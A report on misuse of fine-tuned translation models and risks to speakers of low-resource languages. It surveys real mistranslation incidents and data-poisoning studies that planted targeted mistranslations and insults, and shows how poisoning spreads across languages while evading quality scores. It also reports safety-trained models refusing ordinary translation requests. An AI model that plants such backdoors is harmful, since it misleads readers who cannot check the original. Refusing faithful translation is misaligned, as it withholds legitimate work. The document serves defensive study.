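# Misuse of fine-tuned translation models and safeguards for speakers of low-resource languages

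## Translation models and fine-tuning on small data

Machine translation software uses a translation model, a neural network that has learned from examples to turn text in one language into text in another. Companies and research groups publish many of these as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small, chosen dataset, can teach a published model a new language or the vocabulary of a clinic or a court. It can also teach the model to insert insults, slant a text for or against somebody, or help with requests that it used to decline.

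The risk is greater for speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital text, few translated sentence pairs and few language tools, however many people speak them. Tens of millions of people speak Amharic, yet FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, holds about 280,000 documents in Amharic compared with 428 million in German, according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of abuse detection from Meta and two universities. Speakers of such languages depend more on models adapted with little data and have fewer tools for checking what the adaptation did.

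### How a translation model learns

The raw material is parallel data: sentences paired with their translations. A program first cuts each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the source sentence and predicts the translation one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token in the recorded translation becomes more probable. For a source sentence x and a translation made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training drives down the sum

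L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the summed training loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so low-probability tokens change the weights most. The loss doesn't measure whether a translation is accurate or decent. If the training pairs translate a neutral word as an insult, the model is trained to produce the insult. Researchers have planted wrong translations of chosen names in this way.

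Some models only translate. The best known is NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 and which covers about 200 languages. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the translation from them. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports that encoder-decoder models still dominate production translation because they respond faster and need less memory than general language models. If a user asks NLLB-200 how to pick a lock, it should return the question in another language. It was not trained to refuse requests, so fine-tuning has no refusals to remove.

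A general language model such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma first learns to continue text of every kind, then to follow instructions, and its developers usually also train it to decline some harmful requests. Only then is it adapted to translation. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built both general and specialized translation models from the same Llama base. OMT-LLaMA accepts varied instructions and sample translations in its prompt, while OMT-NLLB supports only basic translation, though somebody could in principle fine-tune it to do more. Developers who adapt general models often want to keep the models' wider abilities. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a translation version of Gemma 3 for which general instruction-following examples made up 30% of the fine-tuning mixture, so that the model would keep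 its other abilities. Such a model can still answer a question as well as translate it, so its refusals still matter.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and what a run costs

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

The saving is easy to count. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 values. LoRA does not touch that matrix, W. It learns two thin ones, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model then computes with

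W′ = W + BA

The number 16 is the rank, r. For a matrix of d rows and k columns, the number of trained values falls from d × k to r(d + k), according to *Bridging Scientific Heritage* (2026), a study of Arabic–Russian scientific translation. Here that gives 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values, or 0.8% of the original. The same study used a variant that also stores the fixed weights at lower precision, which cuts memory by about 75% and lets consumer hardware handle models with seven billion weights or more. NLLB-200 needs even less memory. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues adapted its smallest version on a single card with about 4 GB of graphics memory.

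People without a suitable graphics card can pay for a hosted fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists LoRA training of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, at $0.44 per million tokens in October 2026. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) reports token counts that imply roughly 200 tokens for a pair of sentences in English and Odia, a language of eastern India, using the tokenizer of a closely related Qwen model. At that rate, a thousand pairs contain about 200,000 tokens, and one pass over them in one translation direction costs about 9 cents. Ten passes in both directions would cost less than $2. A single pass in one direction would cost $6.40 on the largest model listed, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Odia sentences took about seven times as many tokens as the English ones, so Odia speakers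 pay more for the same amount of training.

Together AI, a competing host, charges a minimum of $4.00 for most fine-tuning jobs and bills separately, by the minute, for running the finished model. In *Training with Ciphers to Enhance In-Context Terminology Learning For Translation* (2026), LoRA training on seven low-resource language pairs took a total of 3.8 to 9.2 hours on one data-centre processor, depending on the size of the model. At this scale, the cost of computing is not a barrier for a language community or anyone else, but good sentence pairs are much harder to get.

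### What small data can do for a language

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no usable machine translation. Alastruey and colleagues tested several systems by translating the English Bible into 1,560 languages. Earlier models produced near-random output for all but their best 300 to 400 languages. The team's own models stayed above that level for about 1,200, although the team warns that no automatic score can show whether the translations read naturally in most of these languages. A single model that covers 1,600 languages will translate many of them badly, and the remedy is to train it further on the few that matter to a given group of users.

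The same team tested that remedy on 25 languages, 20 of them among the hardest for OMT-LLaMA and five with moderate resources. They gathered between 11,000 examples (Ngambay, spoken in Chad) and 300,000 (Swahili) for each language, with much of the material coming from the Bible and other texts that exist in many languages. They compared fine-tuning with retrieval, in which the system looks up similar translated sentences and puts them in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The scores are in ChrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

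| OMT-LLaMA (8 billion weights) | English into the 20 hardest | The 20 hardest into English | English into the 5 others | The 5 others into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released for the test | 24.12 | 29.92 | 43.01 | 48.43 |
| With fine-tuning | 28.91 | 29.03 | 47.49 | 42.69 |
| With retrieval | 26.79 | 36.18 | 44.84 | 53.96 |
| With both | 29.25 | 36.67 | 46.74 | 53.22 |

The rise from 24.12 to 28.91 is probably large enough for readers to notice. In blind comparisons by Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, people clearly preferred the Traditional Chinese translations that scored about four points higher, and they showed no clear preference in three other languages, where the gains were two points or less. But fine-tuning also made translation into English worse, by almost six points for the five better-resourced languages. Alastruey and colleagues suspect the cause is that the data repeats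 the same English verses, each time paired with a different language. Anyone who looks for unexpected changes after fine-tuning as a sign of tampering has to allow for accidental damage like this.

Far fewer examples can help if the model can barely translate into the language to begin with. In October 2026 Bathla and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights on 1,000 Odia–English pairs, and its score into Odia rose from 7.18 to 25.13 ChrF++. They then added 40,000 untranslated sentences in each language through back-translation, an older technique. The model translates a real Odia sentence into rough English, then trains on recovering the original Odia from that English, so it learns to write real Odia rather than its own output. This raised the score to between 41 and 45, depending on how the model produced the rough translations.

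Those numbers slightly overstate the method's performance, because Google's Gemini produced the Odia side of the training and test sentences. On a separate test prepared by human translators, the score rose from 4.95 to 18.03 with the pairs alone and to about 25 at best with back-translation. Amharic stayed poor, at 10.27 even with the extra text. Back-translation is also much more expensive. A run took 48 to 72 hours on eight A100 processors. That would cost between $770 and $1,150 at $2 an hour per processor, slightly below the going rate in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026).

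In one failed comparison, they trained a copy of the model on its own Odia translations. After three rounds, 99% of its output contained no Odia script, and most of it was English. Its ChrF++ score fell to almost zero, but its score on XCOMET-XXL, a widely used automatic quality metric, was higher than the untouched model's because XCOMET-XXL does not check which language the output is in.

Developers now release translation models for others to fine-tune. Google's *TranslateGemma* announcement recommends its models as a starting point and offers them in three open-weight sizes, the smallest meant for phones and the middle one for laptops. Google tested them on 55 language pairs. Professional translators marked errors in ten pairs and found clear improvement over plain Gemma 3 in several, including English into Marathi and English into Swahili. They also found a decline from Japanese into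 English, which the developers traced to mistranslated names. Google trained the models on nearly 500 more pairs, for which it has no confirmed evaluation. A community that starts from one of those pairs has no published baseline to help it detect later changes.

Fine-tuning is not always necessary. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, a model with 250 sample translations in its prompt did about as well without LoRA training as with it. This approach has a safety advantage for a community, since the developer's weights stay unchanged and a speaker can read every example that influences the output. However, every request must include the examples, and the strongest models in that study were closed and available only through a company's service.

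### Three outcomes that "harmful" blurs

A "harmful" translation model can mean one that faithfully translates harmful text, one that adds harm in translation, or one that has stopped refusing harmful requests. These problems need different tests, and a safeguard against one can make another worse.

A court may need an English translation of a message in Odia in which a man tells a witness that he will burn her house down if she testifies. The correct translation is violent, and any softening is an error. Safety training can interfere by making a model refuse, which leaves the court without a translation it can use. *Safety Tax* (2025) reproduces a reply from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, the model declined and offered more respectful ways to express oneself.

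If the model adds an ethnic slur that the man never used, the translation causes the harm, and a reader who knows only English cannot tell. Researchers call abusive or hateful language that appears in the translation but not in the source "added toxicity", and they measure it by comparing the two texts. A translation can also do harm without containing abuse. If the model renders the threat as "there may be trouble at your house", the witness loses her evidence, and a filter that looks for violent words in the English would pass this version and flag the accurate one.

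Loss of refusals is a problem when a model is asked to do something other than translate. A court's translation model should refuse to write a new threat to a witness, but it can still translate an existing threat word for word. Loss of refusals is usually measured by the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. A test that counts every refusal as a success would penalize the court's model for correctly translating the existing threat.

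*Translate, then Detect* used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model with safety training, to translate online posts into English so that an English classifier could identify the abusive ones. The model refused to translate some posts, so they never reached the classifier. Its refusal rate fell in every language tested after it was fine-tuned on ordinary translation data. Annotators checked a sample of the apparent refusals in five languages and found that the share that were real refusals ranged from 40% in Levantine Arabic to 100% in Thai and German. The fine-tuned model translated every post in the sample, which made it more useful for content moderation. The experiment did not test whether fine-tuning had also made the model more likely to write abuse on request, so the result is not evidence for or against that harm.

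The distinction has a limit, because a faithful translation can also help someone do harm. The man who threatened the witness might have typed his message in English and asked a model to translate it into Odia. He and the court both want an exact translation, so the two uses could be told apart only by knowing who is asking and why, not by the quality of the translation. Harmful use of this kind does not show that anyone has tampered with the model.

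### Who can alter a model

Volunteers, contractors and people who write web pages all supply training text without working on the model directly. In a set of 1,000 translation pairs, a person who supplied 50 has contributed 5% of the training data. Back-translation widens this group because the model learns to produce the untranslated sentences, which often come from the open web.

The person who fine-tunes a translation model chooses the whole dataset and decides what to test afterwards. If they use their own hardware, nobody else needs to see the data or the tests. Checks in a widely spoken language may not reveal what fine-tuning did to a smaller one. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues adapted NLLB-200 to 13 languages with their reinforcement-learning method, tested the results on French, Hindi and Russian, and found no meaningful loss of quality in any of 39 comparisons. This is good for honest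 users, but it also means that normal French output from a model fine-tuned on Basque, for example, is weak evidence of how well it translates Basque.

Distributors republish copies of models, often in smaller or more convenient formats. Before doing so, they can add a LoRA update to the weights. The update BA has the same dimensions as the weight matrix W, so the altered matrix is no larger than the original. Comparing the copy with the developer's original file would reveal the change if the original is still available and both are in the same format. A distributor may also unknowingly pass on someone else's alteration, just as a community group may fine-tune in good faith on a public dataset that a stranger has corrupted.

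A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service uploads training examples and pays by the token, without needing their own machine. The host handles both the examples and the resulting model, so it can inspect them, whereas fine-tuning on a private computer involves no such outside party. To inspect a dataset in Odia or Ngambay, the host would need a person or tool that can read the language.

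## Recorded harm from machine translation

Police arrested a man after translation software mistranslated his morning greeting, and translation software has also inserted the word "terrorists" into the profiles of people who called themselves Palestinian. Nobody has shown that tampering caused either error. Both cases still help in judging the danger of a tampered model, because they show what can happen when people act on a translation without reading the original.

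### Two errors in Arabic

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook with the Arabic caption "good morning". He was standing next to a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. They thought the bulldozer was part of the threat because attackers had used such vehicles before, according to Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017). Police realized their mistake while questioning him and released him after several hours.

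A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest. The police would neither confirm nor deny the fuller account in the newspaper Haaretz, according to the Inquirer's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. If that is right, a colleague who knew Arabic could have prevented the arrest by glancing at the original.

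Facebook apologized to the man and his family and told Gizmodo that it had "taken steps to address this particular issue", without describing the steps. At the time it was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”*. If one translation in a million turned a harmless post into a threat, there would be 4,500 false threats a day, and a company that corrects them only after somebody complains would miss nearly all of them.

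The cause of the error remains unclear. Commenters on *“Good morning” considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, identified the word as *yusabbihhum*, roughly "may He give them a good morning". One noted that changing one letter gives a verb meaning "slaughter them". Another found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning". Several called the greeting colloquial or dialectal, and one suspected that it was missing from the texts Facebook had used to train its software.

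That last suggestion matters because Arabic as a whole is not a low-resource language, but many of its spoken varieties are. According to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*, Meta's paper on its 2023 translation model SeamlessM4T reports plenty of data for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official writing, but less for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. A system that translates Arabic news well can therefore still fail on what a builder writes to his friends.

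In October 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, Instagram, which Meta also owns, mistranslated a user's profile in a way that dialect does not explain. The user had heard from a Palestinian friend that the app was mistranslating profiles, so he tested it by writing in his own that he was Palestinian, followed by the Palestinian flag and the Arabic word *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". Viewers who pressed "see translation" saw "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* describes the screen recording that he posted on TikTok and X.

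Nothing in the profile corresponds to "terrorists", so this is a clear case of added toxicity. It hurt users who described themselves as Palestinian, because the app attached the insult to their own words. 404 Media reported that when the user removed the word "Palestinian" and the flag, the app translated the Arabic as "Thank God". The software could translate *alhamdulillah*, one of the most familiar expressions in Arabic, and failed only when the phrase appeared with "Palestinian" and the flag.

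Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, suspected that the training data was the cause. A modern translation model processes many words together, and people on the web have written "Palestinian" near "terrorist" for years. Nicholas told 404 Media that the model must have picked up the association somewhere in its training data. This explanation fits the user's test well, but Meta had still not given a cause six days after its apology, and others were blaming a disgruntled employee or state interference. The test could not rule these out, because deleting one word at a time can show what triggers a bad translation but not how the association got into the model or whether anyone put it there.

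Meta told the BBC that it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". The user said the error stayed up for at least three hours. A review of content moderation commissioned by Meta had already recommended, in September 2022, that the company improve its staff's skills in Arabic dialects and Hebrew. The reviewers found no intentional racial or political bias, but they examined decisions about posts and accounts, not the translation system.

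### A disputed name in NHK's captions

A translation can cause harm without containing abusive language. On 10 February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, streamed an English-language news programme with live captions in other languages. Software turned the speech into English subtitles, and Google's AI translated those, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a copy of a Japanese news agency's report. When the programme mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, some of the Chinese captions used their Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands.

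Chinese has more digital text than almost any other language, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. A better explanation may be the abundance of Chinese writing about the islands, most of which uses the Chinese name. A model trained to produce the most probable translation will tend to use that name too. Many readers of Chinese know the islands by it, but using it was a serious error for NHK because the choice of name implies a position on who owns them. One caption read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", which combined the Chinese name with the Japanese claim.

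During a report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States, an NHK employee noticed that the captions called the Senkaku Islands the Diaoyu Islands, according to a newspaper story reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). A filter for abusive language would not have stopped this error. To notice it, the employee had to read Chinese and know which name NHK uses. A bilingual checker who didn't know NHK's usage might have passed the captions as correct.

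NHK shut down the whole service the same day. It had run since 2020 and covered nine languages according to the newspaper, or ten according to the news agency. The mistake harmed NHK's reputation, and the reports name no individual victim. But viewers who relied on the Ukrainian or Portuguese captions lost them because of a mistake in the Chinese ones. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, spoke of "unstable translations" and said that the broadcaster urgently needed its own AI translation system. Such a system would give NHK more control over names, but somebody would still need to check each language. At least one member of staff read the Chinese captions.

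### Machine-made text on the Greenlandic Wikipedia

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had almost nobody to do that work. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers and, unlike Chinese or formal Arabic, is clearly low-resource. On 12 September 2025, the Language Committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, agreed to close the edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (Meta-Wiki, 2025) gives the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had filled pages with the often nonsensical output of experimental Greenlandic translation software and, more recently, of tools such as Google Translate.

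One active administrator, with academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been finding and deleting this material. The committee concluded that no lasting community existed to protect the language and moved to close the site and transfer any remaining content to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions. Closing the site removes the bad articles from public view but also leaves Greenlandic without its own Wikipedia.

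There is less evidence of harm here than in the Facebook case. The committee wrote of a risk of harm to the language and of nonsense that "could misrepresent" it, but did not identify any reader whom an article had misled. The plausible victims are learners who mistake the text for real Greenlandic and speakers who look for information and find gibberish under a trusted name.

Later translation models may also get worse, because developers often collect Wikipedia text for training. In a language with little writing online, a few hundred bad articles can make up a noticeable part of that text. A model trained on them will produce more text of the same kind, which somebody may then publish. Data poisoning also works through collected training text, but it involves planting altered examples on purpose, whereas the contributors of these articles may have meant to help.

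Wikipedia editions with more editors can catch machine translation errors that are harder to spot than gibberish. An organization called OKA pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, mostly using language models. Wikipedia editors became suspicious of the results, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*. One of them, Ilyas Lebleu, checked a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France and found that the book page cited for the family's origins did not mention the family. Lebleu then began checking a sample of other translations to estimate how often such errors occurred. Catching a false citation in fluent prose takes a volunteer with time and access to the book, while the Greenlandic edition had one person to deal with everything, including text that made no sense.

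### How extremists use ordinary translation tools

Some harm requires a good translation. Supporters of Islamic State, the jihadist group that once held large parts of Iraq and Syria, want English or Indonesian versions of their propaganda to keep the meaning of the Arabic.

Extremist groups used to need a skilled and committed translator to spread their material in another language. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, gives the example of Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian militant leader who spent part of the early 2010s in prison translating jihadist works from Arabic. His translations led many radicals in Indonesia to swear loyalty to Islamic State and influenced a Malaysian man who attacked a police station years later. Abdurrahman built his reputation by translating existing texts, without having to write new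 ones. Yeo argues that AI lets a group reach its audience without depending on such a translator.

The clearest case involves Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which anyone can download for free. In May 2025, a user of a chat server run by Islamic State supporters shared a video of a man reading aloud in Arabic from an editorial in the group's weekly newspaper. Someone had used Whisper to transcribe the reading and translate it into English subtitles. Another supporter praised the quality of the translation the same day. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025), an analysis for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), reports that the server had more than 10,800 users.

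Whisper also translates lectures and interviews, and Bolpagni gives no indication that anyone had altered it for this purpose. The group appears to have used AI this way before. In August 2023 one of its media outlets announced the death of the group's leader and named his successor. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors such material, judged that the outlet had probably used AI to transcribe and translate the announcement. Klepper (2025) reports in *Making nightmares into reality* that researchers at SITE Intelligence Group, which tracks extremists, have also found Islamic State using AI to translate messages quickly into several languages.

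The extremists gained speed, a wider choice of languages and less dependence on scarce translators. None of these reports measures whether the translations won recruits. The 10,800 figure in Bolpagni's case is the number of accounts on a server for people who already sympathized, not the number of people who watched the video. English subtitles can bring a video more readers, but they may also make it more likely to be removed, because more moderators can recognize it. Bolpagni's monitoring suggests that social media platforms are less likely to remove Islamic State material in Arabic than in English, partly because they lack Arabic-speaking moderators and good training data for Arabic dialects.

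Bolpagni asks AI providers to watch for this kind of use and restrict access. That could work for a translation service that runs on the provider's computers, but it would do little about a copy of Whisper on a private machine, because OpenAI doesn't see the audio or the subtitles.

Translation is now among the main uses of AI by violent extremists of various ideologies, alongside propaganda and attack planning, according to *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026), another GNET analysis. Supporters share advice about tools, and some run channels that teach others to use them. Neves still places extremists well behind cybercriminals in the scale and sophistication of their AI use.

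### What accidents reveal about tampering

None of these accounts describes a translation model fine-tuned to do harm. The recorded events are either uses of ordinary tools or, as far as the public evidence shows, errors. The evidence that fine-tuning can make a translation model harmful comes from experiments. Attempts outside the laboratory may have gone unnoticed, because a successful one might look like a run of bad translations.

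The propaganda cases give little reason to expect propagandists to tamper with translation models. An Islamic State supporter who wants accurate subtitles has no use for a model that distorts the text, and a translation-only model has no refusals to remove. Tampering would make more sense for somebody who wants to mislead the people relying on a translation, such as a political group that wants a rival's name to be translated as an insult. The likely victims in that case are the model's users, who may not know that anyone has changed it.

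Neves found developers advertising custom AI tools to violent extremist communities for harassment and for exposing people's private details, and Islamic State supporters asking one another about "dark" language models. None of the custom tools Neves describes is a translation model. Some language communities are already worried. In October 2026, developers working on Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, argued that its language technology should remain in community ownership to counter malicious uses of AI, as Baker reported in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (2026). They were describing a threat rather than an actual attack.

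Accidental mistranslations are good evidence of the harm deliberate ones could cause, because a reader who cannot check the source has no reason to treat the two differently. A two-word error led police to take a man from a building site and interrogate him, and they would have found it just as persuasive if someone had planted it. The same is true of the terrorist label on Instagram.

These cases also suggest how errors come to light. A Palestinian user told a friend about the Instagram translations, an NHK employee happened to read the Chinese captions, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia's one administrator noticed the errors there. The police learned the truth by questioning the man they had arrested. Each discovery depended on someone who knew what the original meant and could get the attention of whoever ran the service. Speakers of small languages often have no way to do that, which is probably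 also why they are missing from the record. Reporters covered the Arabic and Chinese errors because they involved a large company, a national broadcaster or an arrest. If a clinic's software mistranslated a dose into Ngambay, the patient might never find out, and no newspaper would hear of it.

Accidental mistranslations cannot show how often anyone would plant an error, because that depends on who has a motive and access to a model or its training data. They are also a poor guide to how quickly people would notice tampering. The Facebook and Instagram errors affected expressions that many people use every day, so somebody was likely to run into them, but a person planting an error can choose a name that few users will ever type. Meta could correct the Instagram error for everyone once it knew about it, because it ran the service. If the fault is in an open-weight model that people have already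 downloaded, each of them has to learn about it and replace their copy.

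## Mistranslations planted in training data

As far as anyone knows, the errors on Facebook, on Instagram and in NHK's captions were accidents. Researchers have produced the same kind of error on purpose through data poisoning. They trained translation models on data containing altered examples, then counted how often the models mistranslated a chosen word or name. A planted mistranslation is hard to notice because the model still translates everything else as before. It can also appear in a language pair whose data nobody altered, so bad data in a small language can cause mistranslations for users of a large one.

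### First experiments in German and English

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, trained models that translated German text about helping refugees as "stop refugees" in English, and others that turned "immigrant" into "illegal immigrant". They counted a success when the translation of a test sentence containing the chosen words included the exact planted phrase.

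The team used a small training set of about 197,000 sentence pairs from public talks and removed every correct example of the chosen words. With 16 altered pairs, the success rate for one of the two phrases passed 60%.

They then used 29.6 million pairs to rebuild the German–English system that had won a 2019 competition. This time the data also contained 6,356 correct translations of "immigrant". The last column of the table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a model's output matches reference translations.

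| Altered pairs | Share of the 29.6 million | "Illegal immigrant" planted successfully | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

With 4,096 altered pairs in the training data, the models usually produced the wrong translation, even though correct examples outnumbered altered ones by about three to two. This can't be detected from the BLEU scores. On sentences about immigrants, the smaller models scored better after poisoning, probably because the altered pairs were good translations on that subject apart from one word. A developer who judges a data source by whether it raises scores could therefore trust the poisoned one.

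Xu and colleagues put the amount needed at 0.1% of about 30 million pairs when training from scratch, and 0.02% of the 197,000 pairs when fine-tuning. The first figure is high, since it would mean 30,000 altered pairs and the team never used more than 8,192. The second is rounded up from about 0.016%, or 32 pairs, which would fit on two or three pages. When the team fine-tuned the released competition winner on the public talks with 32 altered pairs mixed in, the model produced the planted phrase nearly 80% of the time.

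Attackers can also plant mistranslations without writing a false translation, by altering text in one language. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) altered only English sentences, of the kind that developers collect for back-translation, to place an insult next to a name such as Albert Einstein's. Translation models sometimes skip words. If the rough German translation dropped the insult, the resulting pair trained the next model to add it when translating a neutral German sentence into English, an error called added toxicity.

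Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller test with 200,000 parallel pairs and as many English sentences. With 1,024 altered sentences, 50% to 69% of the translations that should have named Einstein insulted him. For Van Gogh, the figure was more than 90%. Changing "Earth" to "flat earth" worked only 3% to 40% of the time, because the word is common and the data held hundreds of ordinary uses of it. In a larger test, about 1,000 altered sentences made up 0.02% of five million English sentences, and Wang and colleagues still judged their stronger method highly effective.

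Both teams worked with German, which has plenty of data, and only simulated scarcity by using less of it. But back-translation matters more for languages that lack parallel data, as the Odia experiments showed, and a community with so little text can rarely be selective about its sources.

### What later clean training removes

The effects of poisoned training data did not always last. Xu and colleagues trained models on data containing up to 8,192 altered pairs, then fine-tuned them on 361,000 clean pairs from news commentary. Averaged over the different amounts of poisoning, the attack's success rate never exceeded 3% and was usually close to zero.

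Some of that improvement is illusory. The team varied how many correct examples of "immigrant" the clean set contained. With four or fewer, the fine-tuned model could not produce the word, so it could not produce "illegal immigrant" either. The 3% peak came with eight examples, and with 16 or more the correct translation gradually replaced the planted one. Clean fine-tuning therefore helps most if the clean data includes the attacked words. A few thousand sentence pairs from a clinic, for example, may never mention a politician whose name an attacker has caused the model to translate as an insult.

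The team also ran the experiments in the other order, training a model on correct examples first and then fine-tuning it on poisoned data. The correct examples did little to protect the model. The attack worked better on it than on a model trained from scratch with the same correct and altered examples. The second round of training largely erased what the model had learned about a word in the first, whether right or wrong. For a small language, the second round often uses a dataset that the community gathered itself. Altered examples are most dangerous in that dataset, but it is also the only part of the training data that the community has much chance of reading.

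Another defence is to keep the suspect text but repeat the trusted pairs more often during training. Wang and colleagues (2021) found that this gave partial protection and lowered the BLEU score by more than two points in the small test. In the larger test, the attack still succeeded 43% of the time when each trusted pair was counted eight times.

### From Malay–Javanese to Indonesian–English

Developers now often train a single model on many languages, because data from high-resource languages improves translation for low-resource ones. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors planted in low-resource language data also affect translation for high-resource languages.

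The team trained models on English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil, using 98.78 million sentence pairs in total. Indonesian–English had 54 million pairs and Malay–Javanese only 430,000. The team added 1,024 altered examples, only to the Malay–Javanese data, where they made up 0.24% of the pairs and about 0.001% of the full dataset. Together, the examples contained eight wrong translations, including "Dopey Einstein" for Einstein, "Tesla" for Ford, "irreligious" for "religious" and 73 for 13.

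The team measured success by translating 100 Wikipedia sentences containing each chosen word. The ranges below cover three ways of altering the data, each tested on a model trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned one.

| Direction | Sentence pairs in the data | Altered examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese | 0.43 million | 1,024 | 14–40% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 0.78 million | none | 6–39% |
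| Malay to English | 13.44 million | none | 3–16% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 4.86 million | none | 1–9% |
| Indonesian to English | 54.08 million | none | 13–20% |

The last row matters most because an Indonesian reader of English and an English reader of Indonesian news could both check that dataset and find nothing wrong, yet the model would still mistranslate the chosen words about once in every five to eight attempts. Comparisons between the rows are less exact, since the two Indonesian rows average all eight words and the Malay rows average only six.

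Quality scores showed almost no sign of the poisoning. The model trained from scratch on clean data scored 33.7 BLEU from Indonesian into English, and the poisoned versions scored between 33.6 and 33.9. The version of the attack that reached 20% lowered the Malay–Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2. A developer could have seen this drop by testing that pair separately, but not from the average over all the languages, which stayed at 20.6.

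Human ratings also changed little. A native speaker rated 50 translations from English into Malay, and accuracy fell from 7.7 to 7.6 out of 10. For English into Indonesian, it fell from 7.4 to 7.1. Nobody rated translations from Indonesian into English, the direction with the striking result. With one rater and 50 sentences, differences this small could easily be chance, and ordinary test sentences seldom contain the chosen word. The ratings are good evidence that the poisoned model was still a usable translator, so people would go on trusting it.

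Success rates also varied widely between kinds of words. In a wider test with 4,096 altered examples, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried 70 wrong translations. Success from Indonesian into English ranged from 0.3% for numbers with something added, such as 4,000 for 4, to 32% for Indonesian nouns that Malay doesn't share. The average was 13.5%, so using four times as many altered examples did not make the error spread further.

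Numbers usually stayed correct there because translation models mostly learn to copy them unchanged. This somewhat lowers the risk for an Indonesian clinic that translates doses into English, but not for people who use the poisoned pair. From Malay into Javanese, the same altered numbers came through 36% to 58% of the time.

### Why shared words carry the error

A model of this kind uses the same weights for all six languages and splits their text into tokens from one shared vocabulary. Malay and Indonesian are closely related and share many words. *Tua*, for example, means "old" in both, so the model receives the same token in either language.

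It has other information to go on. Wang and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a translated token t as

p(t | s, c, l)

where s is the source token, c is the surrounding context and l is a tag that identifies the language. In clean data all three affect the choice of t. Their explanation is that altered examples strengthen the link between s and the wrong translation until the model pays less attention to c and l. After enough Malay–Javanese examples in which *tua* goes with "new", the model starts to write "new" for *tua* in an Indonesian sentence as well.

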